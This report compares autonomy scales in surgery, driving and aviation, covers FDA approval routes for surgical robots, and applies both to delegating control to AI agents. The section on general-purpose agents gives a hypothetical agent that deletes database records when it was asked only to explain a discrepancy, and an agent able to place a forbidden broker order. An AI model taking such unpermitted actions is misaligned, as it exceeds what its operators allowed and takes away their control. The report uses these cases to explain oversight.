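# Graded autonomy scales and incident reporting as tools for delegating control to AI

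## How control is handed over in steps

Graded autonomy means giving a machine control over a task in stages, while a person keeps control of the rest. People hand over control in roughly this way in surgery, driving and aviation. Engineers and researchers rank machines on a scale by how much of the work they do, a regulator decides which machines people may use and for what, and manufacturers and users report what goes wrong. Several research groups and companies now propose the same arrangement for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

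### A robot that cuts bone

The TSolution One, a robot made by Think Surgical of Fremont, California, prepares the thigh and shin bones for an artificial knee. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes how surgeons in Singapore use it. The surgeon loads a CT scan of the leg into a planning workstation and chooses the size and position of the implant on a three-dimensional model, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. In the operating theatre, the surgeon opens the knee, pins the leg rigidly to the robot and marks a series of landmarks on the bone so the software can match the real bone to the scan. The surgeon then starts the robot, which makes all the cuts on both bones by itself.

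While the robot cuts, the surgeon holds an override button. ECRI's *Product Review* (2014) of the robot's predecessor, the Robodoc, calls this kind of machine "active", meaning that the surgeon can pause, stop or recalibrate it but cannot physically steer it. The surgeon must supervise because the robot cannot tell one tissue from another. Liow and colleagues explain that the surgeon has to move soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the machine. If the knee lies outside the cutter's working range, the surgeon may have to abandon the robot and finish with ordinary instruments. This makes the surgeon the fallback, meaning whoever or whatever must bring the task to a safe state when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was meant for.

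Four things together settle how much of the operation this machine does, and the same four recur in driving and aviation.

One tool for delegating control in steps is a scale of autonomy levels, each of which sets out which parts of a task the machine does and which the person keeps. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) places the TSolution One at level 3 of five.

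Control can also be handed over through an approval decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Robodoc for hip replacements in August 2008, according to Innolitics' copy of the FDA record (2008). It cleared the TSolution One for knees in October 2019, according to the letter reproduced in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019). The 2019 clearance covers first-time knee replacements in which the surgeon can use rigid bone as a reference for position. Such limits make up the operating domain, the stated conditions under which a system is approved to work.

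Reports from use come next. In its letter, the FDA reminds the manufacturer of its duty to report adverse events. An adverse event is a death, injury or malfunction that someone reports in connection with a device, whether or not the device caused it.

In the last step, somebody decides whether to extend, restrict or withdraw what the machine may do. The 2019 clearance extended the permitted use from hips to knees. An example of a restriction is Think Surgical's recall, begun in March 2018, of 951 cutters whose heads could come off their shafts (RegDataLab, 2018).

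The four parts are only loosely linked in practice, though in principle they form a cycle. The scale describes the possible levels of autonomy, the regulator permits some of them, and it takes the resulting reports into account in its next decision. But Lee and colleagues rated the robot's autonomy five years after it was cleared for knee surgery, on a scale the FDA had not used, and a regulator can approve a machine, extend its approval or recall it without using a scale. The value of the arrangement in each field depends heavily on how closely the parts are connected.

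### Why people delegate in steps

Stepwise delegation means giving a machine more control one step at a time, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. Robodoc, a surgical robot, was introduced this way. Its developers tested it on 26 dogs in 1991 (Caetano da Rosa 2007, *Robodoc*). Surgeons in Sacramento then used it on ten people between November 1992 and February 1993, under a special exemption for trials. The first of those operations took nearly six hours, about twice the usual time, according to an FDA article. A larger trial at several hospitals followed (Bullock, Brown and colleagues 2022, *Robotics in Total Hip Arthroplasty*). Starting with a small group limits how many patients are exposed to any hidden fault in the machine.

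Robodoc's later use in Germany is a warning about large steps. The manufacturer could not yet sell the robot in the United States, so it sold to clinics in Germany, where the law did not then require clinical trials first. About 60 clinics bought one, and surgeons there used it on roughly 10,000 patients between 1994 and 2004. Patients began to complain of muscle damage, limping and chronic pain. *Der Spiegel* ran a critical article in January 2003, and a year later no Robodoc was in use in Germany. Caetano da Rosa credits the press, a patients' group and lawyers with that outcome. The withdrawal came late, and mostly through channels that nobody had set up for the purpose.

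Handing over control in small steps also has a drawback, because full evidence about each step can take years to gather. Caetano da Rosa notes that a fair comparison between robotic and manual hip replacement would have needed about 15 years of follow-up, and no manufacturer could wait that long. Insisting on full evidence before each step may therefore mean never taking the second, but going ahead sooner means deciding on partial evidence.

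Outcomes alone don't show how a supervised machine would perform without its supervisor. If a surgeon moves a tendon out of the cutter's way in fifty operations, all fifty may go well because the surgeon stepped in. One remedy is to count the interventions. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, requires more supervised hours, a lower rate of human intervention and a more dependable fallback for each higher level of autonomy.

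Moving in steps also keeps it clear who is responsible. The FDA's clearance describes the knee robot as working "under the direction of the surgeon". According to Lee and colleagues, today's more automated surgical robots limit risk by making the surgeon review and choose what the machine will carry out. This puts the burden on the surgeon, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it will be enough for machines that decide more. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for companies, which is that an AI agent should have no more freedom than the organisation is prepared to answer for. But naming a responsible person does not by itself get an injured patient compensation. The German patients' suit against the manufacturer failed in California because the court held that the matter belonged in Germany. Lawyers in Germany had to prove gross errors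 of treatment case by case.

Another reason to hand over control in steps is that people can take some of it back. Bullock and colleagues write that after the trouble with fully active robots, manufacturers turned to designs that returned some control to the surgeon. With the Mako system, now the most widely used, the surgeon moves the robotic arm by hand and the software keeps it within a planned boundary. Zheng and colleagues likewise want companies to be able to expand or restrict what an AI agent is allowed to do without reassessing its capabilities.

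Withdrawing an AI system's permission to act does not undo what it has already done. A clinic can switch a robot off tomorrow, but it cannot put back bone that the robot has milled away. Zheng and colleagues make the same distinction for software. A programmer can undo a change that a coding agent has saved to a version-controlled repository, but the commands an agent sends to a chemical process have permanent effects. Delegating in steps works best where both the permission and the action can be reversed. Where only the permission can be reversed, the early steps have to be small enough that people can tolerate the mistakes.

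### Distinctions that are easy to lose

Automation, which is often confused with autonomy, means that a machine carries out work someone has laid down for it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. The Robodoc was highly automated, since it milled without a hand on the tool, but it had little autonomy in a demanding sense, since it could not change the plan during the operation. Descriptions of it therefore differ. The review *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* calls the Robodoc "fully autonomous", Lee and colleagues put its successor in the middle of their scale, and since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted" for the whole class, to stress that surgeons stay in control. These labels describe different things (who moves the cutter, who makes the plan, who is in charge),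 and a scale is useful only once its designers have decided which of them it ranks.

A system's capability is what it is able to do, and its permission is what it may do without asking a person. Surgeons in Singapore were replacing knees with the TSolution One by 2017, two years before the FDA cleared that use in the United States, though the machine was equally capable in both countries. Similarly, *ARC* notes that a robot able to run unattended in a warehouse is not automatically permitted to do so in a care home. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as an upper limit on how much freedom makes sense for a system. Risk, reversibility and accountability then determine how much it gets. A very capable system may therefore be tightly restricted, while a weaker one may have more freedom within a narrow task.

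According to *Defining AI Agents*, most attempts to grade the autonomy of AI agents rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well a system performs. These tests cannot show how often an agent will involve its user, because designers can set that separately from the agent's capability.

An autonomy level does not measure risk either. Lee and colleagues say this of their own scale, since risk depends on the procedure. Their level 3 includes both the bone-milling robot and a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants, but a mistake in a femur is likely to do more harm than a mistake with a follicle. For the same task, risk should still rise with the level, because a person has fewer chances to catch an error.

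The most common error in using incident reports is to read a count as a rate. A rate requires a reasonably complete count and a measure of exposure, the amount of use (operations, miles, flight hours, tasks) by which to divide it. In 2007 about 200 legal proceedings over the Robodoc surgical robot were pending in Germany, and surgeons had done about 10,000 operations with it. The ratio is 2 per cent, but this is not the robot's injury rate. Some injured patients never sue, and some who sue had complications that also follow operations by hand, so the figure would need a comparison with manual surgery in similar patients. Complaint counts alone also cannot show which clinics are more dangerous. The accident hospital in Frankfurt did 4,931 of the operations, so it could have the most complaints without being more dangerous than the others.

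The completeness of incident records depends partly on who must report. Mandatory reporting laws require someone, usually a business, to report certain events. Under voluntary reporting, users, practitioners or members of the public can submit reports. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, warn that a legal requirement does not guarantee reports, and cite evidence of low compliance. Some voluntary systems encourage reports by offering confidentiality or protection from penalties. Neither kind of system produces a random sample of incidents. A rise in reports can mean more accidents, more use, or more people willing to report.

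Medicine mostly uses the term "adverse event" and transport uses "incident", but Bommasani and colleagues treat the two as names for much the same kind of monitoring. A near miss is an event that did no harm but could easily have done so. Suppose a surgical robot's cutter heads for a ligament and the surgeon presses the stop button in time. There is no injury to report, but a person deciding whether to let the robot work unsupervised would want to hear about it. Near misses also happen more often than injuries, so recording them can reveal a fault sooner. Supervisors can easily neglect to record them, because stepping in is their ordinary job.

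### Agents without a fixed task

Zheng and colleagues define an AI agent as a computer system that perceives its environment, reasons, plans and acts to achieve goals. A general-purpose AI agent does this over many steps with software tools, and its developers have not built it for one task or setting. Suppose a manager asks one to find out why two sales reports disagree. The agent opens the company's database, writes a short program to compare the records, finds that one batch was entered twice, and deletes the duplicates. Nobody specified these steps in advance. The same agent, with much the same tools, might later answer customers' letters.

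The agent had a password that allowed the deletion, but it did not have permission, because the manager had asked only for an explanation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar example of a research agent that can compose a valid order to a stockbroker although its operator has forbidden it to place orders. Telling the agent in its instructions that it is a researcher may influence its behaviour, but enforcing the limit requires a separate control that blocks the order. The gap between capability and permission is narrower for the knee robot, which can do little except mill the planned shape in a leg that somebody has pinned to it.

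An arrangement developed around single-purpose machines may not carry over easily to agents like these, because each of its parts depends on something that is readily available with the knee robot. The scale has a known task to divide between person and machine, and the regulator can write down an operating domain. Operations are easy to count, so exposure can in principle be measured, and an injured patient can usually be identified even if the cause is disputed. The surgeon who serves as fallback stands at the table and can see the cutter. For an agent that moves between databases, letters and computer code, none of this exists by default, and somebody would have to create it.

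There is a serious argument that control can be handed to general-purpose AI in steps. Zheng and colleagues point out that human organisations routinely separate ability from authority. An employee may be able to do a job alone but still need approval first, or may have authority only within a limited scope. Employees are general-purpose too, and companies delegate to them in steps. How far the comparison holds depends on whether good conduct in one task predicts an AI agent's conduct in the next as well as it does a person's, and on whether anyone can see enough of what the agent does to judge.

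## How autonomy levels are defined in surgery, driving and aviation

Before people can hand over control in steps, they have to agree on what the steps are. Engineers have written many scales to define these steps since the 1970s. Current scales in surgery, driving and aviation use similar numbers for quite different divisions of work between people and machines.

### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, drew up an early and much-copied scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They were writing about underwater vehicles whose operators sat far away and had to cope with slow communication, which made it attractive to leave part of the work to a computer. In the shortened form that later writers use, the ten levels are roughly these:

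1. The computer gives no help.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation once the person approves.
6. The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports only when the person asks.
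9. The computer acts and reports only when it judges a report necessary.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6, because the computer needs a person's agreement to act up to level 5 but not from level 6 onwards. From that point, a person who is distracted for a moment has in effect agreed. The computer does the same work at levels 7 to 9, and these levels differ only in how much it tells the person.

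This scale is mostly about decisions and has little to do with how the computer got its information. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by dividing a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and giving each stage its own level. A system then has a profile of four levels instead of a single number.

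Suppose an aircraft has a traffic display and an altitude hold. The traffic display tracks nearby aircraft and works out which will come too close, but the pilot decides what to do and steers. The altitude hold keeps the aircraft at the height the pilot sets, but has no information about traffic. The display is highly automated in the two early stages, and the altitude hold only in the last. If each system were rated with a single number, one would rank above the other or they would be equal. Either way, the pilot could not tell from the number which part of the job remained or which kind of mistake to watch for.

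The profile also allows more precise advice. Parasuraman and colleagues thought designers could often automate the gathering and analysis of information to a high degree, provided the system was reliable. For risky decisions in air traffic control, they recommended that the computer do no more than suggest an option (level 4 on the older scale).

A profile is harder to remember than a single number, though, and harder to fit in a headline or sales brochure. The best-known scales in driving and surgery still use a single number.

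### Driving: who watches the road

The standard scale for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known by its document number, J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards, prepared it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The scale covers what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which is the work of operating a vehicle in traffic. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for hazards and responding to them, and tactical choices such as when to overtake. It excludes deciding where to go and when to set off.

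A car's SAE automation level depends on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, who takes over when the system cannot continue driving, and whether the system works only under certain conditions (which SAE calls the operational design domain).

- At level 0 the driver does everything, even if the car can give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest.
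- At level 2 the system does both, but the driver must watch the road and supervise.
- At level 3 the system does the whole driving task within its operating domain. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must take over when the system asks, or when something obvious breaks, such as part of the suspension.
- At level 4 the system is its own fallback. If it fails or is about to leave its operating domain, it brings the car to a safe state, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.
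- At level 5 the system can do this anywhere that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive.

The person who takes over at level 3 can be outside the car. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists remote support and the boundary between levels 3 and 4 among the subjects that the 2021 edition clarified. SAE classes a feature as level 3 if it ever relies on a remote person as the fallback. A level 4 vehicle may have a remote assistant, but the system must be able to reach a safe state without one.

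SAE assigns levels to features, and one car may have features at several levels. It might offer level 1 cruise control, level 2 assistance on motorways, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 parking. The car's level at any moment depends on which feature is switched on. Emergency braking and lane keeping assistance have no level of their own because they act only briefly.

Even specialists can get this wrong. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the scale, gives lane keeping assistance as an example of level 1, although SAE excludes it by name. The paper seems to mean a system that steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane, which SAE calls lane centring and counts as level 1.

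ISO and SAE began revising their joint text in August 2023, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. SAE published its new edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), in September 2026. It keeps the six level numbers but replaces the short names with longer descriptions. Level 4, formerly "High Driving Automation", is now described as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions, which come later in the document. The new edition also states that it is not a safety standard.

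### Surgery: who makes the plan

Surgical researchers borrowed the driving scale and changed what it measures. In a 2017 editorial in *Science Robotics*, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels for medical robots: no autonomy (0), robot assistance (1), task autonomy (2), conditional autonomy (3), high autonomy (4) and full autonomy (5). Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues explain how these levels apply during an operation in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*. A level 2 robot can carry out one task by itself but cannot understand or change the overall plan. A level 3 robot can adjust a plan locally and determine which task comes next. A level 4 robot draws up the plan, carries it out and revises it if necessary. The higher levels depend mainly on planning, which the SAE driving scale largely leaves out.

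The International Electrotechnical Commission's technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1, also from 2017, instead describes a medical device's "degree of autonomy" by how the operator and the machine share four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. This is similar to the four-stage profile of 2000. Lee and colleagues criticise the report for relying on technical measures alone, without practical benchmarks for development or an account of how surgeons and robots interact.

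Lee and colleagues based their own scale, Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), on Yang's numbering, the same four functions and comments from surgeons. Level 0 is an operation without a robot, so the scale for robots starts at 1.

At level 1 the surgeon controls every movement, though the robot may filter out a hand tremor or resist a movement in the wrong direction. At level 2 the robot can carry out a preprogrammed task that the surgeon selects, using information the surgeon supplies. A level 3 robot proposes plans for the individual patient, and the surgeon chooses or revises one before the robot carries it out. A level 4 robot chooses the plan itself and needs only the surgeon's approval. It may request help in extreme circumstances but must be able to finish without help. A level 5 robot needs neither approval nor help. Most of the robots that Lee and colleagues rated are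 at level 1.

The two surgical scales look almost identical, but they can assign different levels to the same robot. The da Vinci, a widely used system for keyhole surgery, copies the movements that a surgeon makes at a console. Attanasio and colleagues put it at level 0 because it makes no decisions, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 1 because a robot is present and assists. Attanasio and colleagues reported around 2021 that commercial surgical robots were still at level 0, and Lee and colleagues placed none there in 2024, but much of that apparent progress comes from the change in definition.

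LASR also differs from the SAE driving scale in that it rates each robot at the highest level it can reach, while SAE rates the feature in use. A level 3 robot keeps that rating even when a surgeon uses it for a level 1 task.

### Aviation: who has the authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a scale specifically for AI. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines three levels, each split in two, according to what the system does and how much authority the person keeps.

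At level 1, assistance, a 1A system helps a person gather or interpret information, and a 1B system helps the person decide what to do. At level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, the system also acts. At level 2A, "cooperation", the system carries out tasks directed by a person under a fixed division of work, and the person keeps full authority. At level 2B, "collaboration", the person and the system pursue a shared goal and can redivide the work as they go. The system can make decisions under supervision, and the person has only partial authority.

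Level 3 is advanced automation. At level 3A the system decides and acts by itself, and a person can step in to safeguard the operation, typically after an alert. At level 3B no person supervises or overrides it. The detailed guidance in EASA's 2024 paper covers only levels 1 and 2, so level 3 was defined, but there was not yet a worked-out way to meet it.

EASA's level 1 includes simpler systems than SAE's level 1. A system that only warns a pilot about nearby traffic could be level 1A if it used machine learning, while a blind-spot warning in a car is level 0 on SAE's scale.

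### The scales side by side

The table shows who does what at each level. Yang's scale has no separate rows because it is so similar to LASR. Lee and colleagues do not say explicitly who takes over at LASR levels 2 and 3, but it could only be the surgeon.

| Scale and level | Plans | Acts | Monitors | Takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE 0 | Not rated | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| SAE 1 | Not rated | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
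| SAE 2 | Not rated | System | Driver | Driver |
| SAE 3 | Not rated | System | System | Person, when asked |
| SAE 4 | Not rated | System | System | System |
| SAE 5 | Not rated | System, in all drivable conditions | System | System |
| LASR 0 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| LASR 1 | Surgeon | Surgeon, with robot's help | Surgeon, with robot's help | Surgeon |
| LASR 2 | Surgeon | Robot, for a chosen task | Robot; surgeon may supervise | Surgeon (implied) |
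| LASR 3 | Robot proposes, surgeon chooses | Robot | Robot; surgeon may supervise | Surgeon (implied) |
| LASR 4 | Robot chooses, surgeon approves | Robot | Robot, with surgeon supervising | Robot; may ask surgeon |
| LASR 5 | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| EASA 1A | Person | Person | Person, with system's information | Person |
| EASA 1B | Person, with system's advice | Person | Person | Person |
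| EASA 2A | Person directs | System | Person | Person |
| EASA 2B | Person and system | Person and system | Person supervises | Person, with partial authority |
| EASA 3A | System | System | System, which alerts person | Person, in limited cases |
| EASA 3B | System | System | System | System |

The same level number means different degrees of delegation on different scales. At SAE level 2, the driver must still watch the road. A LASR level 2 robot monitors its own preprogrammed task, and an EASA level 2B system can make decisions that a person only supervises. The difference is greater at level 3. SAE level 3 still requires a person to stay ready to drive, while level 3 in aviation is the top of the scale and includes systems that nobody can override.

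The same word may mean different things even where the columns match. In the SAE rows, "monitors" means watching the whole road environment. In LASR, it can mean the much narrower task of checking the progress of the robot's own cut.

### One robot, two answers

Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One, a bone-milling robot for knee replacements, at LASR level 3 (conditional autonomy) because its planning software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy and the robot then mills the bone by itself.

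That rating is debatable because it depends on how much of the planning one credits to the software. By definition, a level 3 robot proposes strategies and keeps monitoring the surgical environment to update them. But the surgeons in Singapore chose the implant's size and position themselves, and the robot could not recognise soft tissue. A stricter reader might rate it level 2, the level Lee and colleagues gave the AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once a treatment map is complete.

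SAE wrote its scale for road vehicles, so its terms have to be adapted for knee surgery. The robot does all the moving of the cutter, which corresponds to steering and controlling speed. The surgeon must watch for hazards, such as a tendon in the cutter's path, and is also the fallback. The operating domain is narrow. On these criteria the robot is at level 2.

In *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart for the public, SAE International tells people using level 2 automation that they are driving even if their feet are "off the pedals" and they are not steering. By the same reasoning, a surgeon is still operating when the robot does all the cutting.

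The answers differ because LASR counts planning and SAE does not. Choosing the implant and its position would be something like choosing a destination, which SAE treats as outside the driving task. If Think Surgical removed the software's contribution to the plan, the robot would drop to LASR level 2, but its SAE level would stay the same. If engineers instead gave the robot a camera with which it could recognise a tendon, stop in time and call the surgeon, the surgeon could safely look away and the robot would move up to SAE level 3. Its LASR level would still be 3, but that rating would be better justified.

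SAE's 2021 edition also calls its level 3 "conditional", which makes the confusion worse. Someone who knows the driving scale and hears that a hospital's robot has conditional autonomy could conclude that the surgeon doesn't need to watch until the robot signals for help, a dangerous assumption with the TSolution One.

The four-stage profile avoids the dispute. The robot is highly automated in carrying out the action but much less so in choosing it. It is weak at gathering information during the cut, and that is the stage where the surgeon has to compensate.

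### Do the levels rank anything?

People tend to read numbers from 0 to 5 as a ranking. According to Kim and colleagues, Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argued in 2020 that the SAE scale falsely implies that automation grows along a single line, that it directly replaces human tasks, and that more of it is better. Some manufacturers encourage people to read the levels as a ranking by advertising "Level 2+" systems, a label that suggests they are close to level 3 although the driver must still supervise.

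Kim and colleagues also cite a survey from before the first level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. The survey shows that buyers were confused, but not that the scale confused them. Product names may have confused them as much. In another study Kim and colleagues cite, four out of ten vehicles had "pilot" in the name of a level 2 feature.

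SAE replies that its levels are descriptive. In the 2021 edition, it calls them nominal, meaning that the numbers are labels for categories, and rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. It also says that the levels do not imply any order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment. For example, driverless airport shuttles have been at level 4 for decades because they run on a fixed course behind barriers, but a level 3 system that has to handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much harder to build.

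The levels do rank how much of the driving the system is designed to do, which is the order that matters for stepwise delegation. The reply is therefore right about merit and difficulty but goes too far in denying any order. From level 1 to level 4, the system takes on a further part of the driving task at each step, and at level 5 the limits on where it can drive also disappear. In the same document, SAE describes its categories as providing "a step-wise progression through the levels".

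Like the LASR levels, the SAE levels do not rank risk. A level 4 shuttle behind barriers may well be safer than a level 2 car at motorway speed. SAE accepts that, for levels 1 to 4, an accurate description of a feature needs both its level and its operating domain. Kim and colleagues want two separate descriptions, one of what the system can do and where, and another of what the person must do. This would remove much of the confusion but would lose the convenience of a single number.

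SAE's reply also makes it harder to base permission on levels. According to the 2021 edition, the manufacturer assigns the level to express its design intention, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. If a person who should be ready to take over at level 3 falls asleep, the feature remains at level 3. A prototype intended for level 4 is at level 4 even while a test driver supervises it throughout the drive. So the level is not evidence that the system works as intended, and it may not describe how much control people have handed over. LASR ratings also depend partly on makers' descriptions, since Lee and colleagues worked from regulatory summaries and company websites.

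Replacing the scale would not be easy. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute describes automation to the public as assisted, automated or autonomous. These three modes are easier to understand but too coarse for engineers. Some researchers have proposed returning to a version of Sheridan's ten levels, which a later study also found confusing. Kim and colleagues' preference for separate descriptions is only an informed suggestion, since it rests mainly on a three-hour workshop with seven experts in Europe.

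The owner's manuals of six level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, used the makers' own feature names instead of SAE levels. Policymakers in the workshop said they use the levels to explain automation to the public, but refer to specific features and requirements when they draft rules.

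## How surgical robots are approved

The FDA decides which surgical robots hospitals may buy by considering how risky a type of device is and whether a similar one is already on sale, not by using an autonomy scale. These two factors determine which of three routes a manufacturer takes, and broadly how much evidence it has to supply.

### Three routes to the US market

The FDA divides medical devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). General controls, such as rules on labelling, apply to all three classes. For class II devices, the FDA can add special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device.

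Most manufacturers use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the device law. The manufacturer chooses a device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and tries to show that its own device is "substantially equivalent", which FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* explains as being as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA clears the device if the two have the same intended use, any technical differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer's tests support the comparison. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a defence of this route, put its share at 98 per cent of the devices that need a review before sale.

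A device without a suitable predicate automatically starts in class III, regardless of its risk. The manufacturer can use the De Novo route to request class I or II instead. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the manufacturer explains which controls would keep the device safe and effective, weighs its probable benefits against its risks, and submits bench tests and, where relevant, clinical data. The FDA aims to decide within 150 review days. If it grants the request, it creates a new device type and publishes a summary of the evidence. Later manufacturers can then use the device as a predicate for their own 510(k) submissions. If the FDA declines, the device stays in class III and the manufacturer may not sell it. The manufacturer can then gather more data and try again, or apply for premarket approval.

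Premarket approval is the normal route for class III devices. The manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and effective using evidence about the device itself, usually including clinical trials, rather than a comparison with an older product. Lee and colleagues describe this route as the most stringent, and often much slower and more expensive.

The clearance of Robodoc, a robot that mills bone for hip replacements, shows how much depends on precedent. FDA (2008) cleared it by 510(k) as a class II "stereotaxic instrument". The regulation for that category, reproduced in Innolitics' *Orthopedic Computer Controlled Surgical System*, describes a rigid frame for positioning probes in the brain or spinal cord. One of the predicates in Innolitics' copy of the clearance appears to be Mako's Tactile Guidance System. A filing for that system from about the same time, also copied by Innolitics,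 describes an arm that only limits where the surgeon's tool can go. So a robot that cut bone by itself seems to have reached the market partly through a comparison with one that left the cutting to the surgeon. A blog post, *The FDA clearance of the ROBODOC system* (2008), pointed out that makers of similar automated robots could now use Robodoc as a precedent.

### What the FDA had cleared by 2023

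Lee and colleagues provide the best baseline. They screened 37,981 records from FDA databases, covering clearances from 2015 to 2023, and found 49 surgical robots, all in class II. The table combines their totals with the regulatory route they list for each robot.

| LASR level | Robots | 510(k) | De Novo | With clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 38 | 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
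| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 44 | 5 | 19 |

The approval route did not follow the robots' level of autonomy. All three level 3 robots were cleared through 510(k), and four of the five robots that went through De Novo, the harder route, were at level 1.

Clinical evidence was more common for robots with higher autonomy levels. Six of the seven robots above level 1 had it, compared with 31 per cent of those at level 1. Reviewers may have asked for more evidence when a robot did more by itself. But seven robots are too few to separate the effect of autonomy level from that of the type of operation, and the count does not distinguish large trials from small ones.

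The autonomy ratings are less reliable than the device classes and regulatory routes, which come from FDA records and don't depend on anyone's reading of the scale. A single researcher screened the records and matched them to robots, and the team applied its own scale. If a second rater had moved two or three robots between levels 1 and 2, the percentages would look quite different.

More recent figures are less detailed. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a professional society's report on a December 2026 meeting, gives a total of more than 50 robotic systems with FDA authorisation, though it may use a different definition of a robot. The FDA has continued to use the De Novo route for machines that surgeons control. In February 2024 it granted a De Novo request for MIRA, a miniature robot for freeing the colon during bowel surgery. According to the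 record at Innolitics, MIRA is limited to adults at least 5 feet tall and weighing at least 100 pounds. In July 2026 Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, which a surgeon operates from a console, also received De Novo authorisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026). Both robots would probably be at level 1.

### How small differences add up

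A manufacturer may use a predicate that itself came to market by comparison with something older. Each device in such a chain can be close to the one before while the last has little in common with the first. Critics call this predicate creep. Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010), in *Left to Their Own Devices*, give a short example:

- In 1995 the FDA cleared a system that tests for illicit drugs.
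- In 2005 it cleared software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, with the drug test as predicate.
- In 2008 it cleared a test that identifies where a tumour began, with the autoimmune software as predicate.

The three have in common that a computer program compares a sample with a database.

Surgical robots have longer chains of predicates. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a model of the keyhole-surgery robot that the FDA cleared in February 2009. They found 50 different devices under 15 product codes, the labels the FDA uses to group similar devices. One branch begins with instruments that destroy tissue by freezing it, the oldest of which was cleared in 1981. These served as predicates for devices that cut and seal tissue with energy, which then served as predicates for computer-controlled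 surgical systems. Another ancestor is a surgical sponge, which is included because an early version of the robot came with its own set of basic instruments, so an unusual ancestor doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

More importantly, clearances rarely included data from patients. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite a 2022 study of robotic surgical systems in which only 19 clearances, or 7.3 per cent, included clinical data, and 73 included no supporting data. The 7.3 per cent figure is much lower than the 39 per cent in Lee and colleagues' review, mainly because the earlier study counted individual clearances and Lee and colleagues counted whole robots. One robot can accumulate many clearances for new instruments and modifications.

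Predicate creep has done harm with other devices. The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, combined three features from three earlier devices. Nobody tested the combination in patients before it went on sale, and the manufacturer had to recall the implant because it shed particles. Lefkovich and Rothenberg do not claim that the da Vinci's chain of predicates made it dangerous. They note that it had been on the market for over 15 years without a major recall, although their own table lists 24 recalls of moderate severity for the Si model alone. They also consider some creep necessary, because manufacturers could not improve on a predicate if they were only allowed to copy it.

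The FDA no longer accepts "split" predicates, where a manufacturer matches one older device for intended use and another for technology. But most of the big jumps that Lefkovich and Rothenberg found came from combining several intermediate devices, which the new rule still allows. They suggest that the FDA map all predicate relationships and require extra evidence, such as a small clinical trial, when a device differs sharply from its closest predicate.

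### Software that changes after approval

Public records do not always show what a robot's software does. Lee and colleagues found two robots whose FDA submissions reported machine learning (software that derives its rules from data). Manufacturers advertised machine learning for three more, the Artas iX, CORI and Artemis, but the FDA summaries for those robots did not mention it. Lee and colleagues did not investigate why. The companies may have exaggerated, or the full submissions may have covered software that the summaries left out. Lefkovich and Rothenberg point out that manufacturers write these summaries partly to protect trade secrets. A surgeon cannot tell from the summary whether the FDA examined the feature.

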